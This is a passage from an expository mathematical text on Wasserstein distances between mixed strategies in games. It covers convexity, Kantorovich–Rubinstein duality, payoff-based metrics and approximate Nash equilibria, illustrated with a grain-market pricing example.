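W_1 is convex, meaning that W_1(tμ + (1 − t)μ′, tν + (1 − t)ν′) ≤ tW_1(μ, ν) + (1 − t)W_1(μ′, ν′) for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1. If π is an optimal coupling of μ and ν, and π′ is an optimal coupling of μ′ and ν′, then tπ + (1 − t)π′ is a coupling of the two mixtures on the left, and its average distance is the right-hand side. The inequality follows because W_1 is the smallest average distance over all couplings.

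For s above 1, W_s is not convex, and the seller's strategies A and B are a counterexample. Both play 9 when a fair coin lands tails. On heads, one plays 4 and the other plays 5. The distance between their actions is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so convexity would require W_s(A, B) to be at most the average, ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5. But W_s(A, B) = (½)^(1/s), which is more than 0.5 for every s above 1, and about 0.71 for s = 2.

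Among the convex metrics that extend d, W_1 is the largest. To prove it, let κ be any such metric, let μ and ν have finite support, and let π be an optimal coupling of them. Because the rows of π add up to μ and its columns to ν, both strategies are mixtures with the same weights:

μ = Σ π(x, y) δ_x and ν = Σ π(x, y) δ_y,

where the sums run over all cells (x, y) of the table. Applying convexity repeatedly, one cell at a time, gives

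κ(μ, ν) ≤ Σ π(x, y) κ(δ_x, δ_y) = Σ π(x, y) d(x, y) = W_1(μ, ν).

The coupling acts here as a shared random device that assigns action x to one seller and y to the other. Therefore, any extension of d that exceeds W_1 anywhere, as W_2 does, cannot be convex.

If κ is also continuous with respect to W_1, the inequality extends to strategies with infinite support, because finitely supported strategies can approximate any strategy arbitrarily closely. One can construct these approximations by cutting the action set into small pieces and moving the probability of each piece to one of its points.

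W_1 is the largest convex metric that extends the distance between pure actions, but other convex metrics also extend it. For prices, let κ(μ, ν) be the larger of the absolute difference between the average prices and half of W_1(μ, ν). This is a convex metric, and it gives |x − y| for two pure prices x and y, but it puts ½δ_0 + ½δ_1 and δ_½ only 0.25 apart, while W_1 puts them 0.5 apart.

Banakh uses the same coupling argument, with d in place of κ, to compare average actions. If the action set is convex, like an interval of prices or the ways to split a budget, and d is a convex metric, then the average actions of two mixed strategies are never farther apart than the strategies themselves. The averages can be closer, since ½δ_0 + ½δ_1 and δ_½ are different strategies with the same average.

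If the seller can charge only 4, 5 or 9, the mixed strategies form a triangle whose corners are the pure strategies. The ground metric fixes the distances between the corners at 1, 4 and 5, and an extension assigns a distance to every other pair of points. *The problem of describing central measures on path space of graded graphs* (2014) defines the Kantorovich metric as the extension that comes from the largest possible norm.

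A distance that comes from a norm depends only on the difference μ − ν and scales with it. Since A − B is half of δ_4 − δ_5, such a distance between A and B must be half of the distance between 4 and 5. This holds for W_1, but W_2(A, B) is 0.71 times the distance between 4 and 5, so W_2 does not come from a norm.

### The same result as a set of rules

Computer scientists also reached this characterisation, while looking for rules for reasoning about programs that make random choices. They write x +_r y for "x with probability r, otherwise y". Under three of the rules, a choice between x and x is just x, and the order and grouping of the options don't matter as long as the probabilities are adjusted to match. Bacci, Mardare and colleagues (2022), in *Sum and Tensor of Quantitative Effects*, read the notation s =_ε t as "s is within ε of t". The last rule, called interpolative, is convexity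 in this notation. If x is within ε of x′ and y is within δ of y′, then x +_r y is within rε + (1 − r)δ of x′ +_r y′.

A metric space with mixing operations that obey these rules is an *interpolative barycentric algebra*. In 2016 Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin studied which upper bounds ε on the distance between two finite mixtures follow from only these rules and the distances between single points. The smallest such ε is the Wasserstein distance W_1.

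For A and B, price 4 is within 1 of 5 and 9 is within 0 of itself, so 4 +_½ 9 is within 0.5 of 5 +_½ 9. For A and C, the rules allow us to rewrite "always 9" as 9 +_½ 9. Then 4 is within 5 of 9 and 9 is within 0 of itself, so A is within 2.5 of C. Each proof describes a coupling, because it pairs portions of one strategy with portions of the other.

Reasoning of this kind usually needs a rule with infinitely many premises. Given proofs that s is within 0.6 of t, within 0.51, within 0.501 and so on, the rule lets us conclude that s is within 0.5 of t. Mio (2025), in *Compact Quantitative Theories of Convex Algebras*, proves that the interpolative theory does not need this rule, so every true bound has a finite proof, which a computer can check. This makes sense because two finitely supported strategies have an optimal coupling with finitely many cells, and one can write that coupling out as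 a proof.

In their 2018 paper, Mardare and colleagues treat all the exponents on any complete metric space, compact or not. Their *Wasserstein algebras* replace the interpolative rule with one about s-th powers:

κ(x +_r y, x′ +_r y′)^s ≤ r κ(x, x′)^s + (1 − r) κ(y, y′)^s.

By the coupling argument, W_s is the largest extension of d that obeys this rule. The choice of s therefore determines how distances combine when two players share a coin. If the coin is fair and the players end up at distance 1 on heads and 0 on tails, the rule allows a distance between their mixed strategies of up to 0.5 for s = 1 and up to 0.71 for s = 2.

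### Why mixed strategies are an easy case

Borsoni extends a distance from the corners of an arbitrary convex set to the whole set. To compare two points, he writes each as a mixture of corners and takes the smallest Wasserstein distance between the mixtures over all the ways of writing the points. This extension is always convex with exponent 1 but generally not with larger exponents. It may also fail to be a metric.

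The triangle inequality can fail when the same point is a mixture of pure actions in two different ways. For example, if a square has corners a, b, c and e in order, there is a valid metric on the corners in which opposite corners are 1 apart and neighbouring corners are 10 apart. The centre is an equal mixture of a and c, which puts it 0.5 from a. It is also an equal mixture of b and e, which puts it 0.5 from b. The path from a to b through the centre therefore has length 1, although a and b are 10 apart.

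Borsoni restores the triangle inequality by using the length of the shortest chain of points, but then a and b are at most 1 apart and the new distance no longer extends the old one. His main application is to quantum physics, where the same mixed state can arise from many mixtures of pure states. For some distances between quantum states the triangle inequality holds without this change, and for others it is not known whether it does.

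Mixed strategies avoid the problem because each can be written as a mixture of pure strategies in exactly one way. An equal mixture of a and c is a different strategy from an equal mixture of b and e, even if both have the same average, and the W_1 distance between them is 10. Since each mixture is unique, the coupling is the only choice left in Borsoni's recipe, which gives W_s.

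## The distance as the largest gap in expected payoff

So far W_1 has been a minimum over couplings, which are not part of any game. It also equals a maximum over functions of a single action. A payoff is such a function once the other players' actions are fixed, and this connects the distance to games.

A function f on the action set is 1-Lipschitz if f(x) − f(y) ≤ d(x, y) for all actions x and y. For prices, this means that its graph is never steeper than 1 in either direction. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem states that

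W_1(μ, ν) = max (∫ f dμ − ∫ f dν), over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

Half of the proof takes one line. For any 1-Lipschitz f and any coupling π of μ and ν,

∫ f dμ − ∫ f dν = ∫ (f(x) − f(y)) dπ(x, y) ≤ ∫ d(x, y) dπ(x, y).

The equality holds because x has distribution μ and y has distribution ν under π. So the gap in the expectation of f is at most the average distance under any coupling, including the one that minimizes that distance. Showing that the gap is as large as W_1 for some f is harder.

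### A certificate for A and B

Suppose a buyer needs one tonne of grain and can always get it elsewhere for 5. If the seller charges x, the buyer pays the smaller of x and 5, so the buyer's payoff is the 1-Lipschitz function f(x) = −min(x, 5). Against A, the buyer pays 4 or 5 with equal probability, so the expected payoff is −4.5. Against B, the buyer always pays 5, so the gap in expected payoff is 0.5.

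The obvious coupling of A and B has an average distance of 0.5, so no 1-Lipschitz function can have a gap above 0.5. The buyer's payoff rules out any coupling with an average distance below 0.5. Together, these bounds prove that W_1(A, B) = 0.5, with no need to check any other coupling or function.

When a coupling and a function match like this, the inequality in the one-line proof is an equality, so f(x) − f(y) = d(x, y) for every pair (x, y) that the coupling gives positive probability. Linear programmers call this condition complementary slackness. For A and B, it requires f to fall by 1 from 4 to 5 but hardly restricts f at 9. The function f(x) = −x therefore works too. It is the payoff of a buyer with no other supplier, who pays 6.5 on average against A and 7 against B.

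Which functions have a gap equal to the distance depends on the two strategies. The buyer with no other supplier pays 6.5 on average against A and 9 against C, so the gap is 2.5, which equals W_1(A, C). For the buyer who can go elsewhere, the gap is only 0.5. A and the strategy "always 6.5" are also 2.5 apart, but neither buyer's payoff has a gap that large. The buyer with no other supplier pays 6.5 on average against both. The function |x − 6.5| has a gap of 2.5, because its average is 2.5 under A and 0 under "always 6.5".

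The same method works when the best coupling is hard to see. Kamtue (2018), in *Combinatorial, Bakry-Émery, Ollivier's Ricci curvature notions and their motivation from Riemannian geometry*, applies it to two walkers who start at neighbouring points x and y of a small network. Each walker stays put with probability p and otherwise steps to one of three neighbouring points at random. The distance between the distributions of their positions is 1 − p if p is at most 1/4, and (2 + p)/3 if p is larger. The formula changes at 1/4 because x has to receive probability below that value and has some to spare above it. In each range, Kamtue proves the formula by giving a coupling and a 1-Lipschitz function with equal values.

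### Two sets of numbers from linear programming

To prove the harder half for finitely many actions, we write the requirements on the table π as charges. For any numbers f(x) and g(y), consider

Σ d(x, y) π(x, y) + Σ f(x) [μ(x) − row total of x] + Σ g(y) [ν(y) − column total of y].

If the table has the right totals, both brackets are zero and the expression equals the average distance. If some total is wrong, one can choose f and g to make the expression arbitrarily large. So W_1(μ, ν) is the minimum, over all tables without negative entries, of the expression's maximum over f and g.

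By the duality theorem of linear programming, we may take the maximum and the minimum in the opposite order without changing the result. Regrouping the terms gives

Σ f(x) μ(x) + Σ g(y) ν(y) + Σ [d(x, y) − f(x) − g(y)] π(x, y).

Now f and g come first, and the table responds to them. If d(x, y) − f(x) − g(y) is negative for some cell, larger and larger entries in that cell push the expression down without limit. If it is negative for no cell, the best table is all zeros and the last sum vanishes. Therefore W_1(μ, ν) is the maximum of Σ f(x) μ(x) + Σ g(y) ν(y) over all f and g with

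f(x) + g(y) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y.

The numbers f(x) and g(y) are called Kantorovich potentials. In *Computational Optimal Transport*, Peyré and Cuturi (2018) explain them with the example of a firm that needs goods moved from its warehouses to its factories. A haulier offers to do the whole job, charging f(x) per unit collected at x and g(y) per unit delivered to y, regardless of which warehouse supplies which factory. The firm checks that f(x) + g(y) never exceeds the cost of moving a unit directly from x to y. If the offer passes this check, the bill cannot exceed the cost of any plan the firm could carry out itself. By duality, the highest bill that passes equals the cost of the cheapest plan.

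For A and B there are four checks:

- f(4) + g(5) ≤ 1
- f(4) + g(9) ≤ 5
- f(9) + g(5) ≤ 4
- f(9) + g(9) ≤ 0

The dual objective is ½[f(4) + f(9) + g(5) + g(9)]. Adding the first and last constraints shows that it is at most 0.5. Setting f(4) = 1 and the other three values to 0 satisfies all four constraints and gives 0.5, so the maximum is 0.5. The two constraints we added correspond to the two cells that the optimal coupling uses.

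### From two potentials to one function

The theorem has one function where linear programming gives two. We can merge them because d is a metric. Given f and g that pass the checks, define

h(x) = min over y of [d(x, y) − g(y)].

This function has three properties:

- It is 1-Lipschitz. By the triangle inequality, d(x, y) − g(y) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, y) − g(y) for every y, and taking the minimum over y gives h(x) ≤ d(x, x′) + h(x′).
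- It is at least f, because f(x) ≤ d(x, y) − g(y) for every y.
- Its negative is at least g. Choosing y = x in the minimum gives h(x) ≤ d(x, x) − g(x) = −g(x).

Replacing f by h and g by −h therefore never lowers the total, so ∫ h dμ − ∫ h dν is at least Σ f(x) μ(x) + Σ g(y) ν(y). If f and g are optimal, the gap of h is at least W_1(μ, ν), and the one-line proof shows that it is also at most W_1(μ, ν). For A and B, the charges above give h(x) = min(|x − 5|, |x − 9|), the distance from x to the nearest price that B plays. Its average is 0.5 under A and 0 under B.

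This step fails for W_2 because squared distances do not satisfy the triangle inequality. A function with f(x) − f(y) ≤ (x − y)² for all prices x and y must be constant. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n steps of length 1/n, f can change by at most 1/n² in each step, and so by at most 1/n in total, for every n. The dual formula for W_2 therefore uses two functions instead of a single payoff.

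The theorem extends to infinite action sets by approximation. For each n, there are finitely supported strategies μ_n and ν_n within 1/n of μ and ν. The finite case gives a 1-Lipschitz function h_n on the whole action set under which the expected payoffs of μ_n and ν_n differ by W_1(μ_n, ν_n), which is at least W_1(μ, ν) − 2/n. Replacing μ_n and ν_n with μ and ν changes this gap by at most 2/n, so the gaps come arbitrarily close to W_1(μ, ν) as n grows.

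Let h_n be 1-Lipschitz functions whose gaps converge to W_1(μ, ν). We can subtract a constant from each h_n so that they are all zero at one chosen action. They then lie between −D and D, where D is the diameter of the action set. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, some subsequence converges uniformly. Its limit is 1-Lipschitz and has a gap of exactly W_1(μ, ν).

This formula proves the triangle inequality for W_1 without the gluing lemma. For any 1-Lipschitz payoff function f, the difference in expected payoff between μ and ρ is the difference between μ and ν plus the difference between ν and ρ, and these are at most W_1(μ, ν) and W_1(ν, ρ). Taking the supremum over f gives W_1(μ, ρ) ≤ W_1(μ, ν) + W_1(ν, ρ).

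### What the theorem means in a game

Suppose that moving one player's action a distance d changes a payoff by at most d, whatever the other players do. Then replacing that player's mixed strategy μ by ν changes the expected payoff by at most W_1(μ, ν), and for some payoff function with this property the change is exactly W_1(μ, ν). The bound applies to the player's own payoff and to the opponents' payoffs. It also holds when the opponents randomise, since that only averages the changes.

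If payoffs change by at most L per unit of distance, dividing them by L shows that the largest possible change in expected payoff is L·W_1(μ, ν). For example, a rival who charges 8 in the grain market earns 8 more for each unit the seller adds to its price. Compared with A, the rival expects 4 more against B and 20 more against C, and both gains are 8 times the distance from A.

These gaps reach the bound because the rival's payoff is a straight line in x. In a particular game, payoffs may change by much less. If the seller switches from A to "always 6.5", the distance is 2.5, but the rival's expected payoff does not change. W_1 is the right worst case for someone who knows only how fast payoffs can change.

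The theorem is useful for replacing players' complicated strategies with simpler ones. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) replaces strategies that vary smoothly with a player's information with step functions. It shows that this moves the distribution of outcomes only a small Wasserstein distance, so expected utilities change little. The same reasoning gives bounds for approximate equilibria.

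### Which distance between actions?

W_1 has the same units as the ground metric d. In the seller example, W_1(A, B) is 0.5 if prices are in euros and 50 if they are in cents. Payoffs change a hundredth as much per unit of distance when prices are in cents, so the bound L·W_1 stays the same. A statement such as "the strategies are within 0.5 of each other" therefore needs a unit, and preferably also the rate at which payoffs change.

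Units matter more when an action has several parts. Suppose a seller chooses both a price and a delivery time, and the distance between two offers is the price difference plus c times the difference in days. Raising the price by 1 is a smaller change than delivering two days later if c = 1, but a larger one if c = 0.25. So the value of c can affect which of two strategies is closer to a third, and the prices and dates alone do not determine c.

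One solution is to let the payoffs decide. The intrinsic metric puts two actions of a player as far apart as the largest difference that switching between them can make to anyone's payoff:

ρ(x, x′) = max |u_k(x, a) − u_k(x′, a)|, over all players k and all actions a of the other players.

Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) introduced an intrinsic metric for zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies. Harris, Stinchcombe and Zame use the formula above in *Nearly compact and continuous normal form games* (2005) and credit it to Fudenberg and Levine.

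Vrieze's version compares weighted sums of the players' payoffs, so one player's gain can cancel another's loss. Suppose one player chooses an amount z and receives it, while a second player loses 2z. With weights 1/2 and 1/4, the sum is ½z − ¼ · 2z = 0 for every action, so all the actions are at distance zero even though both players' payoffs depend on z. Vrieze infers that two actions at distance zero give every player the same payoffs, which is false in this example. Comparing payoffs player by player, as Harris and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

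Under ρ, every payoff in the game is 1-Lipschitz in the player's action, because ρ(x, x′) is the most that any payoff can change when the player switches from x to x′. The distance ρ is also the smallest with this property. The bound from the theorem then needs no constant L, and W_1 is in units of payoff.

In the grain market, raising the seller's price from x to x′ changes the seller's payoff by (x′ − x)(10 + y − x − x′) and the rival's by y(x′ − x). Taking the largest absolute value over all y from 0 to 10 gives

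ρ(x, x′) = |x − x′| · max(10, 20 − x − x′).

So 4 and 5 are 11 apart, and 4 and 9 are 50 apart. With ρ as the ground metric, W_1(A, B) is 5.5 and W_1(A, C) is 25. Both distances equal gaps in expected payoff when the rival charges 10. The seller then expects 81.5 from A and 87 from B, and the rival expects 65 against A and 90 against C.

Even with the intrinsic metric, W_1 can be larger than any gap in the game's own payoffs. The strategies A and "always 6.5" are 25 apart, but the rival's expected payoff is the same against both, and the seller's differs by 6.25. The function with a gap of 25 is 10|x − 6.5|, and neither merchant has a payoff like that.

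### Duplicate actions and games that do not fit

The intrinsic metric is a pseudometric, meaning that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality but may put two different actions at distance zero. Suppose the law caps grain prices at 8, so that a merchant who posts a higher price collects only 8 and buyers treat the offer as 8. Then posting 9 and posting 10 give both merchants the same payoffs whatever the rival does, so ρ(9, 10) = 0. W_1 is then also a pseudometric, because the distance between "always 9" and "always 10" is zero although they are different probability measures.

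The usual remedy is to merge such duplicates, as Vrieze does. Harris and colleagues note that ρ is zero exactly when two actions are strategically equivalent, and that it is a metric on the classes of equivalent actions. Vrieze shows that these classes form a compact metric space, and that an equilibrium of the game with the classes as actions is also an equilibrium of the original game.

The intrinsic metric also determines whether one can embed a game in a compact game with continuous payoffs. Harris and colleagues prove that, for games with bounded payoffs, this is possible exactly when, for every ε, each player has a finite set of actions that comes within ε of all their other actions under ρ. Bertrand competition, in which the cheaper merchant sells all 20 tonnes, fails this test. If a seller charges 8.99 rather than 9, a rival at 8.995 sells nothing instead of 20 tonnes, so the two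 prices are about 180 apart. Any two different prices above 5 are likewise at least 100 apart, so no finite set of prices comes close to all of them.

Because the distance is tailored to payoffs, it changes with the game. If the rival can charge at most 5, the intrinsic distance between the seller's prices 4 and 9 falls from 50 to 25, even though the seller's own options are the same. Doubling all payoffs doubles every distance but doesn't change the equilibria. Price differences are therefore better for comparing a seller's behaviour across markets, or when the payoffs are not known.

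### Same convergence, different numbers

In the grain market, ρ(x, x′) is always between 10 and 20 times |x − x′|. Averaging over any coupling preserves these bounds, so W_1 computed from ρ is between 10 and 20 times W_1 computed from price differences. The same sequences of strategies therefore converge under both distances. Peyré uses the same argument on finite action sets to compare W_1 with the total variation distance, which comes from the ground metric in which any two different actions are at distance 1.

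Peyré and Cuturi point out that if d is a distance, so is d^p for any p between 0 and 1. The two distances agree on convergence but need not be within constant multiples of each other, so a payoff can be Lipschitz for d^p without being Lipschitz for d. For example, √x is infinitely steep at 0, so no constant L bounds its changes by L times the price difference. But |√x − √y| ≤ √|x − y|, so √x is 1-Lipschitz when the ground metric is the square root of the price difference.

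W is the distance built from price differences, and V is the one built from their square roots. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so V ≤ √W. The difference d between any two prices is at most 10, so d ≤ √10 · √d, which gives W ≤ √10 · V. These two bounds imply that if either distance shrinks to zero, the other does too.

The two distances can still rank strategies differently. For example, one strategy always charges 8, and another charges 9 with probability 0.7 and 5 with probability 0.3. With price differences, their distances from "always 9" are 1 and 1.2, so "always 8" is closer. With square roots of price differences, the distances are 1 and 0.6, so the mixed strategy is closer.

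## What closeness implies for payoffs and equilibria

Suppose that moving one player's action a distance d, with the other actions fixed, changes every player's payoff by at most L·d. By the duality theorem, no player's expected payoff then changes by more than L·W_1(μ, ν) when that player switches from μ to ν. If several players switch, adding up the changes one player at a time shows that the total is at most L times the sum of the W_1 distances between their old and new strategies.

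### Near an equilibrium, nobody can gain much

Take an equilibrium, and let each player j play a strategy within r_j of their equilibrium strategy. To bound what player i could gain by switching to some action x, we need three comparisons:

- The other players have moved, which can make x more profitable than it was in equilibrium, but by at most L times the sum of their distances.
- In equilibrium, x earned no more than player i's equilibrium strategy did.
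- Player i's actual payoff falls short of the equilibrium payoff by at most L times the sum of everyone's distances, including r_i.

Adding these up, player i can gain at most

L(r_i + 2 Σ_{j≠i} r_j).

The profile is therefore an ε-equilibrium, where ε is the largest of these numbers over all players. The other players' distances count twice because changes in their strategies can both raise the payoff of x and lower the payoff of player i's current strategy.

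Some games reach this bound. In one, the first player chooses x from 0 to 2 and receives (x − 1)y, and the second player chooses y from 0 to 1 and receives −y. Here L = 1, and x = 0, y = 0 is an equilibrium. If the second player chooses y = 0.1 instead, the first player gets −0.1 and could get 0.1 by switching to x = 2. This gain of 0.2 is exactly 2L times 0.1, the distance between the second player's two strategies.

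The bound is usually much larger than the actual gain from deviating. In the grain market, a merchant's payoff changes by at most 20 per unit of its own price and at most 10 per unit of the other's, so L = 20. At the profile (9, 9), each merchant's price is at distance 1 from equilibrium, so the bound is 20(1 + 2) = 60, but the actual gain is only 0.25. When its rival cuts its price from 10 to 9, a merchant loses 9 if it charges 9 and 9.5 if it charges 9.5. The bound adds these losses as if they were separate errors, but only their difference affects the gain.

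The bound is also loose in Adam and colleagues' zero-sum game, where the second player mixes 1 and −1 with probabilities 0.78 and 0.22. Rounding these to 0.75 and 0.25 moves probability 0.03 a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance between the old and new strategies is 0.06. The payoff has slope at most 11, so the first player can gain at most 11 · 2 · 0.06 = 1.32 by changing strategy. The first player's best response moves from 0.2 to 0.125, and switching to it gains only about 0.011.

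### Payoffs without a Lipschitz constant

A continuous payoff can be infinitely steep at some points, as √x is at 0. We can then use its modulus of continuity ω(δ), the most that the payoff f can change between two actions at most δ apart. On a compact set, ω(δ) shrinks to zero with δ. Wang (2026), in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches*, proves that for every δ > 0,

|∫ f dμ − ∫ f dν| ≤ ω(δ) + (2M/δ) · W_1(μ, ν),

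where M is the largest absolute value of f.

The proof uses a pair of actions drawn from an optimal coupling. If the actions are at most δ apart, their payoffs differ by at most ω(δ). Otherwise, their payoffs differ by at most 2M. The average distance between the actions is W_1(μ, ν), so by Markov's inequality they are more than δ apart with probability at most W_1(μ, ν)/δ.

For √x on the interval from 0 to 1 and strategies 0.001 apart, the best choice of δ is about 0.025, which gives a bound of 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. When ω is concave, as it is here, the average of ω(d(x, y)) is at most ω of the average distance, so the payoffs differ by at most ω(W_1) = √0.001, or about 0.03. The payoffs of the pure actions 0 and 0.001 differ by exactly this amount. Wang's bound is cruder, but it holds for every continuous payoff, and it goes to zero with W_1, as follows from letting W_1 go to zero with δ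 fixed and then letting δ go to zero. So in any continuous game, for every ε > 0, a profile close enough to an equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium.

Wang needs the inequality for mean-field games, in which each player responds to the distribution of a large population rather than to particular opponents. These games are easier to solve with infinitely many players than with a finite number N. For large N, the infinite-player solution is an ε-equilibrium of the N-player game if a deviating player's experience in each period is close in W_1 to the experience predicted for the infinite-player game. If that distance falls like 1/√N and payoffs are Lipschitz in the population's distribution, then ε also falls like 1/√N.

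Without this closeness, the conclusion can fail for every N. In Wang's counterexample, players judge strategies by the worst way nature could move people between two states. Joining an activity pays 1 minus κ times the share of the population in the bad state, and staying out pays 0. Suppose κ = 2 and payoffs are discounted by a tenth each period. With infinitely many players, the population stays in the good state, so joining always pays 1. With N players, nature can put everyone in the bad state from the second period on. Joining then pays 1 in the first period and −1 in every later period, for a discounted total of 1 − 9 = −8. Each player could gain 8 by staying out, however large N is.

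### An approximate equilibrium can be far from any equilibrium

The converse bound fails even in a game with one player, because players who can gain little by deviating may still be far from any equilibrium. Suppose the player chooses x from 0 to 1 and receives −εx. No strategy loses more than ε, so every strategy is an ε-equilibrium, but the only equilibrium is δ_0. For every positive ε, the strategy "always 1" is at distance 1 from δ_0, the largest distance possible on this action set.

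The payoff −x^20 in this game ranges from 0 to −1, but a player who chooses 0.79 loses less than 0.01 compared with the best action, 0. The loss is this small because payoffs are nearly flat around the equilibrium. A Lipschitz constant cannot rule this out because it only limits how steep payoffs are.

A weaker converse does hold. In any continuous game, for every r > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that every ε-equilibrium lies within r of some equilibrium, player by player. Suppose this were false for some r. Then for every n there would be a 1/n-equilibrium that is not within r of any equilibrium. The mixed strategies on a compact action set form a compact space under W_1 (as the next section explains), so some subsequence of these profiles converges to a profile σ. Expected payoffs also converge, by the bound for continuous payoffs. No player can gain more than 1/n by deviating from the nth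 profile, so in the limit no player can gain by deviating from σ, and σ is an equilibrium. But profiles late in the subsequence are within r of σ, a contradiction.

The choice of ε depends on both the game and r. For example, if the payoff is −cx for a fixed c, any ε up to c·r works, but no single ε works for all c. The proof also doesn't show how small ε must be.

In some games we can bound the distance between an ε-equilibrium and the equilibrium. Suppose the rival's prices average m. The seller's best price is then b = (10 + m)/2, and a price x earns (x − b)² less than b does. In an ε-equilibrium the average of (x − b)² is therefore at most ε, so the seller's strategy is within √ε of "always b" in the W_2 distance. The price b is |10 − m|/2 away from the equilibrium price of 10, which is at most half of the rival's distance from "always 10". So each seller's distance from equilibrium is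 at most √ε plus half of the other's, and neither can exceed 2√ε. For ε = 0.25 this gives 1, and the profile (9, 9) attains this bound.

In other games no computer program can find a suitable ε. Peng and Peng (2026), in *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, study which axioms are needed to prove that equilibria exist. Proving that approximate equilibria with finite support exist takes only a weak system of axioms, which corresponds roughly to what programs can construct. Proving that exact equilibria exist also requires weak König's lemma, a compactness principle which states that every infinite tree of finite strings of 0s and 1s has an infinite path.

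Their one-player game shows where the difficulty comes from. An action is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and two sequences that first differ after k common digits are at distance 2^(−k). Given an infinite tree, the player loses 2^(−m) for every m at which the first m digits are not in the tree. This payoff is 1-Lipschitz. The player can keep the loss to at most 2^(−N) by taking any string of length N in the tree and adding zeros, but losing nothing requires following an infinite path. Peng and Peng give a procedure that extracts such a path from any equilibrium, mixed or pure.

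Some trees can be described by a program even though no program can compute any of their infinite paths. For such a tree, a program can easily find an ε-equilibrium for every ε, but it cannot compute an exact equilibrium. No program can compute the function from r to ε either. If one could, then for r = 2^(−k), every string in the tree long enough to give an ε-equilibrium would start with k digits that begin an infinite path, and the program could build such a path digit by digit.

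### Replacing a continuum with a grid

An equilibrium on a fine enough grid of actions is an ε-equilibrium of the full game, because every excluded action has an allowed one nearby that gives almost as high a payoff. If payoffs are L-Lipschitz and every action is within r of an allowed one, it is an Lr-equilibrium. *Computing Nash equilibria for integer programming games* (2020) applies this argument to games in which each player solves an optimisation problem, often with integer variables. Its algorithm solves a sampled game with few actions and checks how much players could gain by deviating in the full game.

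This bound depends only on a player's own slope, because the opponents' strategies are the same in both games. For prices in hundredths, r = 0.005 and the bound is 20 · 0.005 = 0.1. The actual gain from deviating at (9.99, 9.99) is 0.000025. The loss from rounding a best response is quadratic in the rounding error here, so a grid ten times as fine makes the gain from deviating a hundred times smaller.

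A solver may also need to simplify the payoffs. If the simplified payoffs are wrong by at most η, a deviation may be worth η more than it seems and the equilibrium strategy η less, so an equilibrium of the simplified game is a 2η-equilibrium of the true one. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games* (2024) uses this bound to handle nonlinear payoffs. With both a grid and simplified payoffs, the total error is at most Lr + 2η.

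As the grids get finer, Lr shrinks to zero, so by the repaired converse the grid equilibria come arbitrarily close to equilibria of the full game. More generally, *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1986) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibria to arise as limits of ε-equilibria of games with smaller strategy spaces. It uses the payoff-based distance between strategies from the last section, which makes every payoff Lipschitz by construction. In Dilmé's summary of the main result, if ε_n-equilibria of ever better approximations converge, and ε_n converges to ε, then the limit is an ε-equilibrium. Conversely, strategies that converge to an ε-equilibrium are ε_n-equilibria for some ε_n that converge to ε.

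A sequence of grid equilibria need not converge, though. In an example of Dilmé's, a single player chooses s from 0 to 1 and receives (s − ½)², so both 0 and 1 are optimal. If the grids alternately leave out 0 and 1, the only equilibrium on the grid switches between 1 and 0, which are a distance of 1 apart. The sequence does not converge, even though each term is an exact equilibrium of the full game. Allowing players to choose nearly optimal actions solves this problem, because a fine grid that leaves out 0 still contains an action close to 0, which is nearly optimal.

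Dilmé (2026), in *Nash Equilibria as Limits of Equilibria of Nearby Finite Games*, proves that every equilibrium of the full game can be found using grids if one may also change the payoffs slightly. The proof samples actions from each player's equilibrium strategy and adds some grid points. If the sample is large enough, playing the sampled actions with equal probability is close to the original strategy, and each of them is still almost a best response. Adding a small bonus to the payoff of each sampled action then turns this approximate equilibrium into an exact one.

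Dilmé also gives a continuous game that shows why the bonuses are needed. Two players each choose 0, −1, or a number from the sequence 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. A player who chooses a positive number a earns a² if the opponent chooses 1 and loses 2a if the opponent chooses a/2. All other payoffs are zero. In one equilibrium, both players choose each positive a with probability a/4, and 0 and −1 with probability ¼ each. The expected payoff from choosing a positive a is then a²/4 − 2a · a/8 = 0. Choosing 0 or −1 also gives zero, so the players are indifferent between all their actions.

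Suppose both players are restricted to finite sets, and let a be the smallest positive number the first player may choose. If the second player has no smaller positive number, a/2 is missing and a cannot lose. Since a also wins whenever the second player chooses 1, the first player would no longer choose −1, and play would be far from the equilibrium. To avoid this, the second player's smallest positive number must be below the first player's, but by the same argument the first player's must be below the second's, which is impossible. Setting one tiny payoff to zero for each player solves the problem.

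### Distances between whole profiles

So far each player has had a separate distance. We can also measure the distance between two profiles at once by taking a list of everyone's actions as a single point. If the distance between two lists is the sum of the players' distances, and players randomise independently, then

W_1(profile μ, profile ν) = Σ_j W_1(μ_j, ν_j).

If we couple each player's two strategies optimally and draw the pairs independently across players, we get a coupling of the profiles whose average distance is the sum, so the left side is at most the right. Conversely, any coupling of the two profiles contains a coupling of each player's two strategies, whose average distance is at least W_1(μ_j, ν_j), so the left side is at least the right. This second inequality does not need independence. Wang uses it to conclude that if the joint distribution of a player's situation and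 the population is close to a prediction, then the distribution of each part is close to its prediction.

Dilmé instead defines the distance between two lists of actions as the largest of the players' distances. Profiles are then no further apart than under the sum, but they can be further apart than any single player's strategies. If two players who always play 0 each switch to tossing their own fair coin between 0 and 1, each strategy moves by 0.5. The profile moves by 1 under the sum and by 0.75 under the maximum, because there is a ¾ probability that at least one of them plays 1.

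The formula fails if players coordinate. Suppose two players watch the same coin and both play 0 or both play 1, with probability ½ each. Each player's own distribution is the same as if they tossed separate coins, so the players' distances add up to 0. But the coordinated pair never plays (0, 1) or (1, 0), while the independent pair does so half of the time. Half of the probability has to move by a distance of 1, so the joint distributions are 0.5 apart. If both players earn 1 − |x − y|, they expect 1 when coordinated and ½ when independent. Players in a Nash equilibrium randomize independently, so the sum of their distances is enough there, but when play follows a common signal, the individual strategies don't determine the joint distribution.

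### Where payoffs jump

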